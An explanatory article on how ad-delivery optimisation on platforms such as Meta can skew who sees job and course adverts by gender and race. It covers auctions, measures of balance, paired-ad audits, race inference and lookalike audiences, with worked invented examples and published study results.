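# Discrimination through ad-delivery optimisation and the limits of balancing a targeting model

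## How an online advert reaches a person

Discrimination through ad-delivery optimisation is a kind of algorithmic bias. Platforms such as Facebook try to show each advert to the people most likely to respond to it. As a result, they can show an advert for a job or a flat mostly to one sex or one racial group, even though the advertiser opened it to everyone. Researchers had suspected this for some time before Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured it on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*, using adverts they had bought themselves.

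The audience for an online advert is selected in two steps. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see the advert, and these people are the eligible audience. In ad delivery, the platform chooses which of them do see it.

Public concern began with targeting, which happens before an advert is delivered. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, bought housing adverts on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later withdrew many targeting options from adverts for housing, jobs and credit. An advertiser can also try to balance its targeting, for instance by giving the model that picks its audience equal numbers of women and men to learn from.

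Much of the evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, so the example here uses its platforms. Suppose a college wants to fill an evening course in programming.

### What the advertiser decides

The college first provides a headline, some text, an image or video, and a link to the page where people can enrol. It then chooses an audience. It can select attributes such as age, gender, location and interests. Ali and colleagues reported in 2019 that Facebook offered more than 1,000 predefined attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. The college can also upload a list of people's names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Meta matches to accounts, or have Meta compile a list of visitors to the college's website. Or it can supply a source audience, such as past students, and ask for a lookalike audience, a larger group that a model selects because its members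 resemble the source audience.

The college can also leave most of the choice of audience to Meta. Meta's *Audiences Overview*, a guide for software developers, describes a "broad" approach in which the advertiser sets only basic restrictions, such as a location, and relies on the delivery system to find the best people within them. This approach gives the platform the largest share of the selection, even though it looks like the fairest choice because it excludes almost nobody.

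Advertisers lose some of these options if the advert offers employment, a category that includes professional certification programmes, according to a trade guide, Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories*. As of May 2026, the rules in Meta's *Special Ad Categories* bar employment advertisers from choosing a gender or using a lookalike audience if they are in the United States or are reaching people there, in Canada or in Europe. These advertisers must also include all ages from 18 to 65 and over, and any location they choose in the US or Canada must cover at least a fifteen-mile radius. They can still use uploaded lists. The evening course leads to no certificate, so we assume that the college keeps all of these options.

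Next, the college chooses an objective, which is what it wants people to do. It might want as many people as possible to see the advert, or it might want clicks or completed enrolments. The objective changes who sees the advert without changing the eligible audience. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, Meta uses the advertiser's optimisation goal to decide which people get the advert. If the goal is app installations, Meta delivers the advert to people who are more likely to install the app. Similarly, if the college asks for clicks, Meta looks for people who are more likely to click.

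Last, the college sets start and end dates and a budget, either per day or for the whole campaign. Meta reviews the advert against its policies and starts delivering it after approval.

### What the platform decides

Each time someone scrolling through Facebook or Instagram reaches a place where an advert could appear, Meta's software has to choose one very quickly, which it does in steps. A retrieval system first cuts tens of millions of candidate adverts to a few thousand, according to Meta's (2024) announcement of Andromeda, a new version of that system. Retrieval already uses a learned prediction of what would suit the person, so an advert can drop out at this point even if the person fits its targeting.

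Larger models then score the adverts that remain. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how two models now divide this work. One processes each person's history in advance and stores a numerical summary of what can be thousands of views, clicks and purchases. A faster model combines that summary with the person's recent activity and the advert being scored. Meta can therefore see large differences between the same two people, even though the college knows only that both live nearby.

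The scores feed an auction. The advert with the highest total value wins the space, and Meta published the formula in several places, among them Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a white paper on its advertising system:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The advertiser bid is the amount the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. Meta bases it on the person's behaviour on and off its platforms, the content of the advert and the time of day. Ad quality is a score for the advert itself. The score falls if people hide or report the advert or if the advert uses sensational language.

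Suppose Robin and Sam are both in the college's eligible audience. For each of them, the course advert competes with a running-shoe advert whose bid is twice as high. Both advertisers want clicks, and ad quality is expressed in cents so that it can be added to the other amounts.

| Person | Advert | Bid per click | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Ad quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
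| Robin | Programming course | 2 dollars | 3% | 6 cents | 1 cent | 7 cents |
| Robin | Running shoes | 4 dollars | 1% | 4 cents | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Sam | Programming course | 2 dollars | 1% | 2 cents | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Sam | Running shoes | 4 dollars | 1% | 4 cents | 1 cent | 5 cents |

Robin sees the course advert, although its bid was lower, and Sam sees the shoe advert. The college did not distinguish between them. The results differ only because Meta predicts that Robin is three times as likely as Sam to click. The course advert beats the shoe advert whenever its estimated action rate is above 2%. If that rate is above 2% for more men than women in the eligible audience, more men will see the course advert.

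In real auctions, platforms also try not to show a person several adverts from one advertiser in quick succession, as Ali and colleagues note, and they may spread a budget over the campaign instead of spending it at once. Meta does this with pacing multipliers, which raise or lower an advert's standing in the auction. The predictions also change during the campaign, because, as Instagram tells its users, the models get better at estimating action rates and ad quality as more people view an advert, give feedback on it or go on to buy something. Early responses to the course can therefore influence who sees it later.

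### Who sets the bid

The college usually controls none of the terms in the formula. Under automatic bidding, it sets a budget and a goal, and Meta decides what to bid for each person in each auction.

Meta's *Bid Strategy*, another developer guide, describes the bidding options. In the simplest, Meta looks for the cheapest results and raises the bid as needed to get them. An advertiser who wants more control can set a target for the average cost of a result, which Meta tries to meet but does not guarantee, or a maximum bid, below which Meta chooses the actual bid. Meta enters an "effective bid" in the auction, which it calculates from the advertiser's strategy, any amount the advertiser has set, and the probability of getting the desired result.

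At Sam's estimated action rate of 1%, the course would need a bid of more than 4 dollars to beat the shoes. While more people like Robin are available at 2 dollars, software set to find the cheapest clicks would choose them instead. Costs can therefore rise as a campaign uses up its least expensive opportunities, as Meta warns advertisers. A small budget may run out before the campaign reaches people like Sam.

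The college sees none of this. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula, including the bid, and that Meta reports neither the bids nor the cost of each individual user to the advertiser. The college gets only running totals of how often the advert appeared, how many people saw it and how many clicked. It can break these down by age, gender and location, though not by race. So it could discover that most of the people who saw the advert were men, but it could not tell from the totals whether women had cost more or whether Meta had predicted that they were less likely to click.

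### What "balanced" can mean

Impressions are the number of times an advert is shown, while reach is the number of different people who see it. Ten impressions might mean that ten people saw the advert once each, or that one person saw it ten times.

Someone who asks for a "balanced" campaign could mean balance in the source audience, the eligible audience, spending, impressions, reach or responses. Suppose the college wants equal numbers of women and men, and balances its source list, the resulting lookalike audience and its spending. The figures below are invented, and assume that a thousand impressions cost 10 dollars when shown to women and 8 dollars when shown to men.

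| Where balance is measured | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source audience (past students) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Eligible audience | 400,000 | 400,000 | 50% |
| Spending | 500 dollars | 500 dollars | 50% |
| Impressions | 50,000 | 62,500 | 44% |
| Reach | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Responses (clicks) | 500 | 250 | 67% |

Showing the advert to women cost more, so the same spending bought fewer impressions among women than among men. The advert still reached as many women as men, because each man saw it two and a half times on average and each woman twice. Women clicked at double the rate of men. Someone would therefore conclude that the campaign had favoured men if they looked only at impressions, or women if they looked only at clicks.

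Equalising one of these quantities may not equalise the others. For another 125 dollars, Meta could show the advert for the course 12,500 more times to women who had already seen it. Impressions would then be equal, but no more women would have heard of the course. Imana and colleagues criticise Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts for this reason, because the settlement measures balance in impressions.

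Balancing a campaign also requires a target, which could be an even split between women and men or the make-up of the eligible audience. If 60% of the eligible audience are women, a campaign that reaches 60% women matches that audience but misses an even split by ten percentage points. The settlement counts as eligible only people who fit the targeting and have received at least one advert on Meta in the past thirty days, and it weights each of them by the number of adverts they received. Suppose there are equal numbers of eligible women and men, and over those thirty days the women received 30 adverts each and the men 20. Women received 60% of all the adverts, so their target is 60% of the campaign's impressions, and a campaign that split its impressions evenly would count as skewed towards men.

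Delivery skew here means a difference between the demographic make-up of the people who saw an advert and a stated baseline. A skewed advert is not necessarily unlawful, because unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on what the advert offers, which law applies and who did what. Ali and colleagues relied on this distinction when they designed their experiments. They ran most of their adverts in areas such as entertainment and lifestyle, where a skewed audience has no legal significance, and ran job and housing adverts only to check whether the effect persisted there. Conversely, an employer who deliberately excludes a handful of older people from a job advert may break the law while barely changing the make-up of the audience.

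Meta's advertising standard on that second kind of conduct, *Discriminatory Practices*, forbids advertisers to run discriminatory content or to use Meta's tools to "wrongfully" target or exclude groups of people. It does not limit skew that arises in Meta's delivery after an advertiser has followed the rule.

The college can decide the gender make-up of its source audience. Its targeting gives it some control over the eligible audience, and it could control spending on women and men by running separate campaigns where the rules allow. Impressions and reach depend on Meta's auctions, and responses depend on the people who see the advert. Meta acknowledged in 2023 that competition between adverts, or differences in people's interests and activity, could affect the distribution of an advert "even with seemingly neutral targeting options". If an advertiser balances its source or eligible audience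 to meet a stated target, can it count on impressions, reach or responses meeting that target too?

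## How skewed delivery is measured from outside a platform

Suppose the college's advert reaches 1,000 people, and Meta reports that 560 of them are men. The college cannot tell why from this count alone. Other advertisers competing to reach women or Meta's predictions could have produced the imbalance, but so could an eligible audience with more men than women, or more men being online while the advert ran.

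In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google was more likely to show adverts suggesting an arrest record when someone searched for a name given mostly to Black babies. But her method could not separate the effect of Google's software from those of competing advertisers and users' behaviour, as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021).

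### The paired-ad test

A paired-ad test compares two adverts instead of judging one. Ali and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 study of Facebook, and it has four steps:

1. The auditor writes two adverts that differ in one respect, such as the image or the job on offer. The difference usually matches an existing imbalance, for instance between a job that mostly men do and one that mostly women do.
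2. The auditor gives both adverts the same audience, budget and objective. Ali and colleagues usually asked for link clicks and set a budget of 20 dollars a day.
3. Both adverts run during the same hours, typically six in that study.
4. The auditor compares the people who saw each advert. Ali and colleagues compared reach, not impressions.

Both adverts will tend to reach more men if more men than women are online that afternoon, if rivals are bidding heavily for women, or if the audience contained more men to begin with. So none of these can explain on its own why one advert reached a larger share of men than the other; that difference comes from how the platform treated them.

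The two adverts might compete with each other. To prevent this, Ali and colleagues generated 20 separate lists of a million random North American phone numbers, so that they could show each advert to a different random group. Facebook matched about 220,000 users on each list. They also repeated some experiments with every advert aimed at all adult users in the United States and found equivalent skews, so competition between their own adverts seems to have mattered little.

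The test measures only the difference between the adverts' audiences, so the result would be zero if both audiences were 60% men. To study competition for users, an auditor has to vary something else, such as the budget. The test also cannot show whether the platform's models used gender itself or behaviour that correlates with it.

Skewed delivery is harder to interpret for job adverts, because the platform might be finding the people best qualified for each job. US law lets employers select on genuine qualifications, so a platform could use this as a defence. Imana and colleagues therefore paired jobs that had similar requirements but were at companies whose workforces differ in gender balance. One pair was delivery driver jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, a grocery service whose drivers are mostly women. They found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications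 could not explain, and no such skew on LinkedIn.

### A worked case

Suppose the college also advertises a bookkeeping course under the same conditions as the programming course. This advert also reaches 1,000 people, 480 of them men. The skew ratio is the number of men divided by the total number of men and women, which gives 0.56 for programming and 0.48 for bookkeeping.

With only 1,000 people per advert, some of this difference could be chance. Ali and colleagues put a 99% confidence interval around each ratio, using a formula that always gives limits between 0 and 1:

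interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the ratio, n is the number of people reached, and z is 2.576 for a 99% interval. The interval is 0.519 to 0.600 for programming and 0.440 to 0.521 for bookkeeping. The programming interval excludes 0.5, so that advert's audience differs significantly from an even split.

The two intervals overlap slightly. If they did not, the college could conclude that the adverts reached significantly different audiences, but an overlap does not prove the opposite. A direct test of the difference settles it:

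Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In this formula, p is the share of men among everyone the two adverts reached, which is 0.52. Z is 3.58, well above 2.576, so chance is a poor explanation.

### Recovering race from location

Facebook reports the gender of the people who see an ad, so an auditor can measure gender skew there directly. It doesn't report their race, and LinkedIn reports neither age nor gender. Both platforms report location, so an auditor can arrange an audience in which a recipient's location indicates their group.

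North Carolina publishes voter records that include each voter's name, address and race, and often a phone number. Ali and colleagues divided the state's most populous television market areas, which Facebook uses in its location reports, into two sets. They then built these lists and uploaded them:

| Market areas | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
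| Greenville–Spartanburg, Greenville–New Bern, Charlotte, Greensboro | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

If an advert aimed at audience A reaches someone in Raleigh, that person is very probably white. If the advert reaches 600 people in the first set of areas and 400 in the second, the auditor infers that about 60% of those 1,000 people were white.

Audience B controls for differences between the areas. If an advert is more popular around Raleigh, it will appear to favour white people in audience A and Black people in audience B. If it favours white people in both audiences, the cause is probably something other than region.

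About 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen areas, perhaps because people were travelling or had moved, and Ali and colleagues could not infer the race of those recipients. The proportion was similar whatever they advertised, so this gap should not create a difference between two adverts. A more serious limit is that only a few US states include race in their public voter records.

### Inferring race from a surname and address

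Elsewhere, auditors may have to infer race before they build the audience. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives.

For example, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that a neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The estimated probability that a resident with this surname is Black is therefore 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

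An auditor building an audience needs one label per person, so they set a probability threshold. A resident whose estimated probability of being Black is between 0.5 and 0.7 counts as Black at a threshold of 0.5 but is left out at 0.7. Meta uses 0.5 in its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it built under the 2022 settlement to move an advert's audience towards its eligible audience.

Inferred race labels are often wrong. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. At a probability threshold of 0.5, 47% of the people labelled Black were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of the people labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

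### How wrong labels hide a skew

To see how such errors affect an audit, Imana and colleagues simulated a paired test with an audience of 30,000 people. BISG labelled half of them Black and half white. The audience actually contained about 9,620 Black people and 19,460 white people, a split of roughly 33 to 67.

The simulated platform showed the second advert to 6.5% of everyone. It showed the first advert to 13% fewer Black people than that rate implies, and to 13% more non-Black people. The table compares what three auditors would conclude. The first auditor knows everyone's race and can build a truly even audience. In this study, a Z above 1.64 counted as significant.

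| What the auditor uses | Black share, first advert | Black share, second advert | Difference | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
| Inferred race | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2.2 points | 1.39 |
| Inferred race, corrected | 27.6% | 33.1% | 5.5 points | 3.73 |

The second auditor misses a real skew. The first advert reached 976 people labelled Black and the second reached 975, but half of the people labelled Black were not Black. The platform showed those people the first advert more often, which made up for the Black people who did not see it.

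Imana and colleagues proved that, in their model, wrong race labels can shrink a measured skew but cannot exaggerate it or create one where none exists. They had expected that such errors could work in either direction. The proof assumes that ad delivery depends on people's true race, or on behaviour closely related to it, and not on the auditor's labels.

The correction works backwards from the platform's totals. The auditor first estimates the error rates from records that include true race. Write B for the share of Black people who saw the first advert and N for the share of everyone else. The advert reached 976 people labelled Black and 1,065 labelled white, so:

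976 = 15,000 × (0.497 × B + 0.503 × N)

1,065 = 15,000 × (0.144 × B + 0.856 × N)

The only solution is a B of about 5.66% and an N of about 7.34%. Applying these rates to the true make-up of the audience gives about 544 Black recipients and 1,429 white ones. The auditor does the same for the second advert and repeats the significance test with the corrected numbers.

The correction matters most in small audits. With an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed skews that reduced delivery to Black people by roughly 8% to 26%, compared with about 3% to 10% for an audience of 60,000. A stricter threshold for labelling people by race also helps. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but the auditor then has to discard everyone whose race is harder to infer from their name and address.

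The corrected Z warrants caution. Imana and colleagues tested the method only on simulated adverts, which behaved exactly as the correction assumes. The method also corrects for the average error but not for random variation around it. In the example, it turned a difference of 2.2 points into one of 5.5, and it would enlarge a chance difference in much the same way. Because the test then treats the corrected numbers as actual counts, it could report a significant skew too often, even if the correction gives a better estimate of the skew's size.

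### People whose gender is unknown

Gender data can have gaps too. Google labels users male, female or unknown based on their settings and browsing. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study of a state government's adverts on Google Search, left unknown users out of the skew ratio because the state wanted to match a population split of 50% men and 50% women. For one campaign, the ratio was 0.550, with a 99% interval of 0.548 to 0.554.

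That interval is narrow, but it covers only chance variation among people with a label. Suppose an advert gets 550 impressions from men, 450 from women and 300 from unknown users. Without the unknown users, the ratio is 0.55. The true figure depends on who they are:

| Men among the unknown users | Men's share of all impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One third | 50% |
| Half | 54% |
| 58% | 56% |
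| All | 65% |

If a third of the unknown users were men, this campaign would be perfectly balanced. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities for their own campaign. The estimate changed little if unknown users were evenly split or resembled the labelled ones, and it rose if 58% were men, one web-analytics firm's estimate for Google's users. These simulations treat every unknown user as a man or a woman. But Google may be more likely to label non-binary people as unknown, and also poorer people, who tend to leave fewer traces online. Dropping unknown users can therefore hide an advert's failure to reach these groups.

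The problem is much smaller on Facebook, where people state their own gender. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, at most 1% of the people in the audiences were not listed as male or female.

### What auditors cannot see

An outside auditor has the same tools as any other advertiser, so they see no more of Meta's bids and estimated action rates than the college does. A paired test can show that Meta delivered two adverts differently, but not which of these terms caused the difference.

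The auditor also cannot see how many adverts the eligible audience has recently received, so even after uploading equal numbers of women and men, they cannot calculate the settlement's target. Meta has those figures, and a reviewer checks its compliance. A paired test does not need these figures because both adverts have the same eligible audience, but it cannot show whether either advert met the target.

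## What balancing a lookalike model controls

The college has a list of 2,000 past students, half of them women, and it wants a lookalike audience that is also half women. Whether it gets one depends on how the lookalike model selects people.

### How a lookalike model selects people

The model uses the people in the source audience as positive examples. It represents each user by features, such as the pages they follow, or by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network learns so that people who behave alike have similar lists. It scores each user by how closely they resemble the source audience. The platform sets a cut-off and puts everyone who scores above it in the lookalike audience.

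*Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (2019) gives the scoring formula that WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, used to recommend articles. The model compares a user's embedding with two summaries of the source audience. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge:

score = 0.3 × similarity to global summary + 0.7 × similarity to local summary

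The global summary describes the source audience as a whole, while the local summary gives more weight to the source members who are most like the user. Suppose many of the college's past students are office workers and a smaller group are gamers. A gamer might have a similarity of 0.5 to the global summary and 0.9 to the local one, for a score of 0.78. Someone with a similarity of 0.7 to both would score 0.70, despite having more in common with the students as a whole.

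*Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (2023) describes a two-step version used at Walmart. Walmart first searches all customers for those with similar embeddings, because this is fast even with very many customers. It then ranks the results by similarity or with a separate classifier.

Some platforms train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell source members from other users. A user's score is the estimated probability of belonging to the source group. But the highest scorers may not be the people most like the source audience, according to *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023). A classifier learns what distinguishes the two groups. If past students read more about software than other people do, someone who reads about nothing else could outscore a typical student.

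This is why a balanced source audience can produce an unbalanced lookalike audience. If half of the past students and half of the population are women, gender does nothing to distinguish the students from everyone else. An interest in software does, and if more men than women in the population have that interest, more men will get high scores. Here are some invented scores for a country with one million women and one million men:

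| Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 32,000 | 28,000 |

The top 1% of the population is the 20,000 people who score above 0.8, and 40% of them (8,000) are women. The top 4% is everyone who scores above 0.7, and exactly half of them are women. So changing the cut-off can change the gender balance of the lookalike audience even if the source audience and the scores stay the same.

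Meta lets advertisers set the cut-off for a lookalike audience anywhere from the top 1% to the top 20% of a country, according to its developer guide, *Lookalike Audiences*. The guide says a source audience needs at least 100 people, and warns that if it has attributes such as gender or geography, the lookalikes "may not adhere to those attributes". TikTok's "balanced" option refers to audience size, not demographics. *About lookalike audiences*, TikTok's guide, describes it as the middle option between a narrow audience of very similar people and a broad audience of less similar ones.

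### Four ways to balance the model

If the platform removes protected features, such as gender, from the model's inputs, the model can still use behaviour that differs between women and men. Suppose women make up 60% of a page's followers and half of the population. The odds that a follower is a woman are then 1.5 to 1, so following one such page reveals little about gender. But if someone follows five such pages, and each choice is independent once gender is taken into account, the odds multiply to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. This matters even if the model never infers anyone's gender, because it only has to find that following those pages is common in the source audience.

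The advertiser could instead balance the source audience. If 80% of the college's past students were men, the model might treat typically male behaviour as a sign of a likely student. A list with equal numbers of women and men would prevent that. Balancing the list would not change how many women and men in the wider population share the students' other traits, which is why the example above produced an audience with only 40% women.

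Reweighting the training examples can balance a source audience without discarding anyone. With 1,600 men and 400 women on its list, the college could make each woman count four times. Reweighting has the same limits as a balanced list, and it also gives anything unusual about those 400 women more influence on the model. Advertisers cannot change how Meta trains its models. The closest documented option is a value-based lookalike audience, which lets an advertiser supply a number for each person on the list. Meta designed this to find people who resemble an advertiser's most valuable customers, so an advertiser who used it to balance women and men would be improvising.

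A quota applies to the selected audience itself. In the example, the college could take the 10,000 highest-scoring women and the 10,000 highest-scoring men, which would put the cut-off below 0.8 for women and above 0.8 for men. Of the four methods, only a quota guarantees that half of the eligible audience are women. It guarantees nothing about other characteristics, so all 10,000 women could be under 30. The college would also need each person's gender and score. Advertisers do not get these scores from Meta, so the college would have to build its own model and upload a list of the people it selected.

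None of these methods controls which members of the eligible audience actually see the advert.

### Special Ad Audiences

Facebook tried the first method, removing protected features, as part of a legal settlement. Between 2016 and 2018, civil rights groups, a labour organisation, workers and consumers brought five lawsuits and charges of discrimination against the company, according to a joint statement on the American Civil Liberties Union's website (ACLU, 2019). In one of the lawsuits, the National Fair Housing Alliance objected that landlords and estate agents could use Facebook's targeting to exclude protected groups from housing adverts. The alliance and other plaintiffs settled on 19 March 2019 (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Facebook Settlement*, 2019).

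Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or zip code. Lookalike audiences could have undermined this change. An employer that could no longer select men could have uploaded a list of its mostly male staff and asked Facebook to show the advert to similar people.

The settlement therefore limited what the lookalike model could use for these adverts. The ACLU's *Facebook Settlement Exhibit A* contains the agreed terms:

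| The model could use | The model could not use |
|---|---|
| Country and region | Zip code |
| Profession and field of study | School |
| Behaviour involving adverts, apps, pages and tracking pixels | Activity in Facebook Groups |
| | Age, gender and relationship status |
| | Religious and political views |
| | "Interested in" |

"Interested in" was a profile field where users could say whether they were interested in men or women. The model could still learn about people's hobbies and tastes from the pages they followed. It could also use tracking pixels, which report visits to other websites.

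The settlement also required a name that did not suggest finding people who "look like" others, so Facebook called the modified tool Special Ad Audiences. The company kept ordinary lookalike audiences for other adverts, so researchers could build both kinds of audience from the same list and compare them.

### Source audiences from 0% to 100% men

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, made this comparison with adverts they ran between 20 October and 15 December 2019. They used New York voter records to create seven source audiences of 10,000 people each, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% men. They then built a lookalike audience and a Special Ad Audience from each source audience, each covering 1% of the US population, or about 2.3 million people.

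Every audience received the same advert, for Google's search engine. The researchers could not use a job advert, because Facebook's software would have detected it and blocked ordinary lookalike audiences.

With the all-female source audience, 96.1% of the people who saw the advert through the lookalike audience were women, compared with 91.2% through the Special Ad Audience. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the first figure as over 97%.) With the all-male source audience, over 99% and over 95% were men, respectively. So most of the skew remained after Facebook removed gender from the inputs.

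For some of the seven source audiences, the difference between the two tools was too small to rule out chance. Sapiezynski and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 3.189 instead of the usual 2.576 because running seven tests makes a false positive more likely.

Whether a difference is statistically significant depends partly on how many people saw the adverts. For the all-female source audience, the difference was 4.9 percentage points. That would have been significant if each advert had reached 2,000 people, when the margin of error would have been 2.4 points, but not if each had reached 400, when it would have been 5.5 points. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weaker evidence than the large skews that both tools produced.

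The researchers found a similar pattern with age. They created six more source audiences, each from a single age group, and both tools mostly reached people close in age to the source audience. The largest change was for the group aged 65 and over, where the people reached through the Special Ad Audience were up to six years younger on average.

### Measuring race before delivery

Sapiezynski and colleagues studied race by measuring the audiences before any advert ran. They made one source audience of 10,000 white voters from North Carolina and another of 10,000 Black voters. They also uploaded a reference list of 900,000 other voters for each race.

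Facebook gives advertisers an estimate of how many people an advert could reach in a day. Suppose a lookalike audience has an estimated reach of 397,000, which falls to 360,000 when the advertiser excludes everyone on the white reference list. About 37,000 reachable people are then in both the audience and the list. If the list alone has an estimated reach of 81,000, the lookalike audience contains about 46% of the reachable people on the list.

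The researchers repeated this calculation with each audience and reference list:

| Source audience | Tool | Share of Black reference list included | Share of white reference list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike audience | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad Audience | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike audience | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad Audience | 10.4% | 35.8% |

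Measured as ratios, the Special Ad Audiences were more skewed than the lookalike audiences. With the Black source audience, the lookalike audience included people from the Black list at 3.8 times the rate of people from the white list, compared with 5.1 times for the Special Ad Audience. With the white source audience, the ratio in favour of white people was 2.5 for the lookalike audience and 3.4 for the Special Ad Audience. When the researchers repeated the test with other randomly chosen source audiences, the difference between the tools was statistically significant only for Black sources, where the Special Ad Audiences were again slightly more skewed.

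These figures describe only the North Carolina voters on the reference lists. Most people in each audience were not on those lists, so the researchers treated the results as only suggestive of the overall racial make-up. Using the same method, they also found that the audiences partly reproduced the party affiliation of the source. A Special Ad Audience built from registered Democrats included 42% of a Democratic reference list and 26% of a Republican one.

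### An employer looking for people like its staff

The researchers then imagined an employer who used a Special Ad Audience to find people similar to its employees, assuming that the tool would avoid gender and age bias. They chose Facebook as the employer. To make the source audience, they generated about 12 million email addresses by putting every combination of two to five letters before "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they made a second source audience of 11,000 matched users from random US phone numbers.

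They ran the same generic job advert to the two resulting Special Ad Audiences at the same time and with the same budget. Men made up 88% of the people reached through the audience based on Facebook employees, compared with 54% for the random one. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second.

Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the advert reached a more male group than the company's workforce. The researchers tested one employer once and did not claim that others would see an equally large skew. They also did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Facebook had removed the fields it agreed to remove, but the remaining information was enough to reproduce much of the skew.

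As an interim measure, they suggested withdrawing both tools and switching off delivery optimisation for housing, job and credit adverts. Meta withdrew Special Ad Audiences in 2022, as Cormican announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (2022).

By contrast, an experiment in Greensboro, North Carolina, found no distinguishable difference in who saw the adverts or acted on them. In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) built lookalike audiences from lists of voters of particular ages and genders, and concluded from this result that the audiences must have included many people outside the groups on the lists. Sapiezynski and colleagues provide stronger evidence that lookalike audiences can reproduce a skew, because they used the same advert with seven source audiences and the results followed the make-up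 of the source. But the Greensboro result is consistent with Meta's warning that lookalikes may not share the source audience's gender. Advertisers therefore cannot rely on a lookalike audience to match its source, whether the source is skewed or balanced.

### Why an even source reached 70% men

Of the seven source audiences, the one with 50% men is the most relevant to the college. About 70% of the people who saw the advert through the resulting lookalike audience were men. An all-male source led to over 99% men, so balancing the source audience reduced the skew but did not eliminate it.

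Sapiezynski and colleagues suggested that competition between advertisers or Facebook's delivery system might have caused the extra skew. The lookalike model could also have caused it by selecting more men. The number of women and men who saw the advert cannot settle this question. Suppose an advert with an eligible audience of 100,000 reaches 700 men and 300 women. Any of these could have happened:

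| Eligible men | Eligible women | Share of eligible men reached | Share of eligible women reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 1.17% | 0.75% |
| 70,000 | 30,000 | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, the eligible audience is balanced and all of the skew arises during delivery. In the last row, the skew comes entirely from the lookalike model. In the middle row, both the model and delivery contribute to it.

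The race test did not have this problem because it measured the eligible audience directly. An advertiser could do something similar for gender by asking for separate reach estimates for the women and men in a lookalike audience. These estimates would show roughly how much of the skew existed before delivery.

Sapiezynski and colleagues also isolated the effect of delivery by targeting three job adverts at the same Special Ad Audience, the one based on random phone numbers. One advert was generic, one was for jobs in artificial intelligence and one was for supermarket jobs.

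| Advert | Men among people reached |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence jobs | 66% |
| Generic job advert | 54% |
| Supermarket jobs | 28% |

All three adverts had the same eligible audience, so the Special Ad Audience model cannot explain the difference of 38 percentage points between the artificial intelligence and supermarket adverts. Even if a quota had made exactly half of that audience women, at least one of these adverts would have reached a group far from an even split, because the skew arose after the model had selected the audience.

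Delivery could have affected the generic advert too, so its 54% figure does not measure the eligible audience. That figure is also well below the 70% for the search-engine advert, even though random phone numbers probably belong to roughly equal numbers of women and men. The advert or its competitors may explain some of the gap, but the two tests also used different source audiences.

### Losing balance before delivery

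A list can become unbalanced as soon as an advertiser uploads it, because the platform cannot match everyone to an account. In their 2025 evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters. Each list had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

The researchers estimated the racial make-up of the eligible audience from adverts with VRS switched on, since the impressions from those adverts should roughly match it. On average, 42% of these impressions went to Black people and 58% to white people, so the researchers used that split as their estimate, although half of the people on each list were Black.

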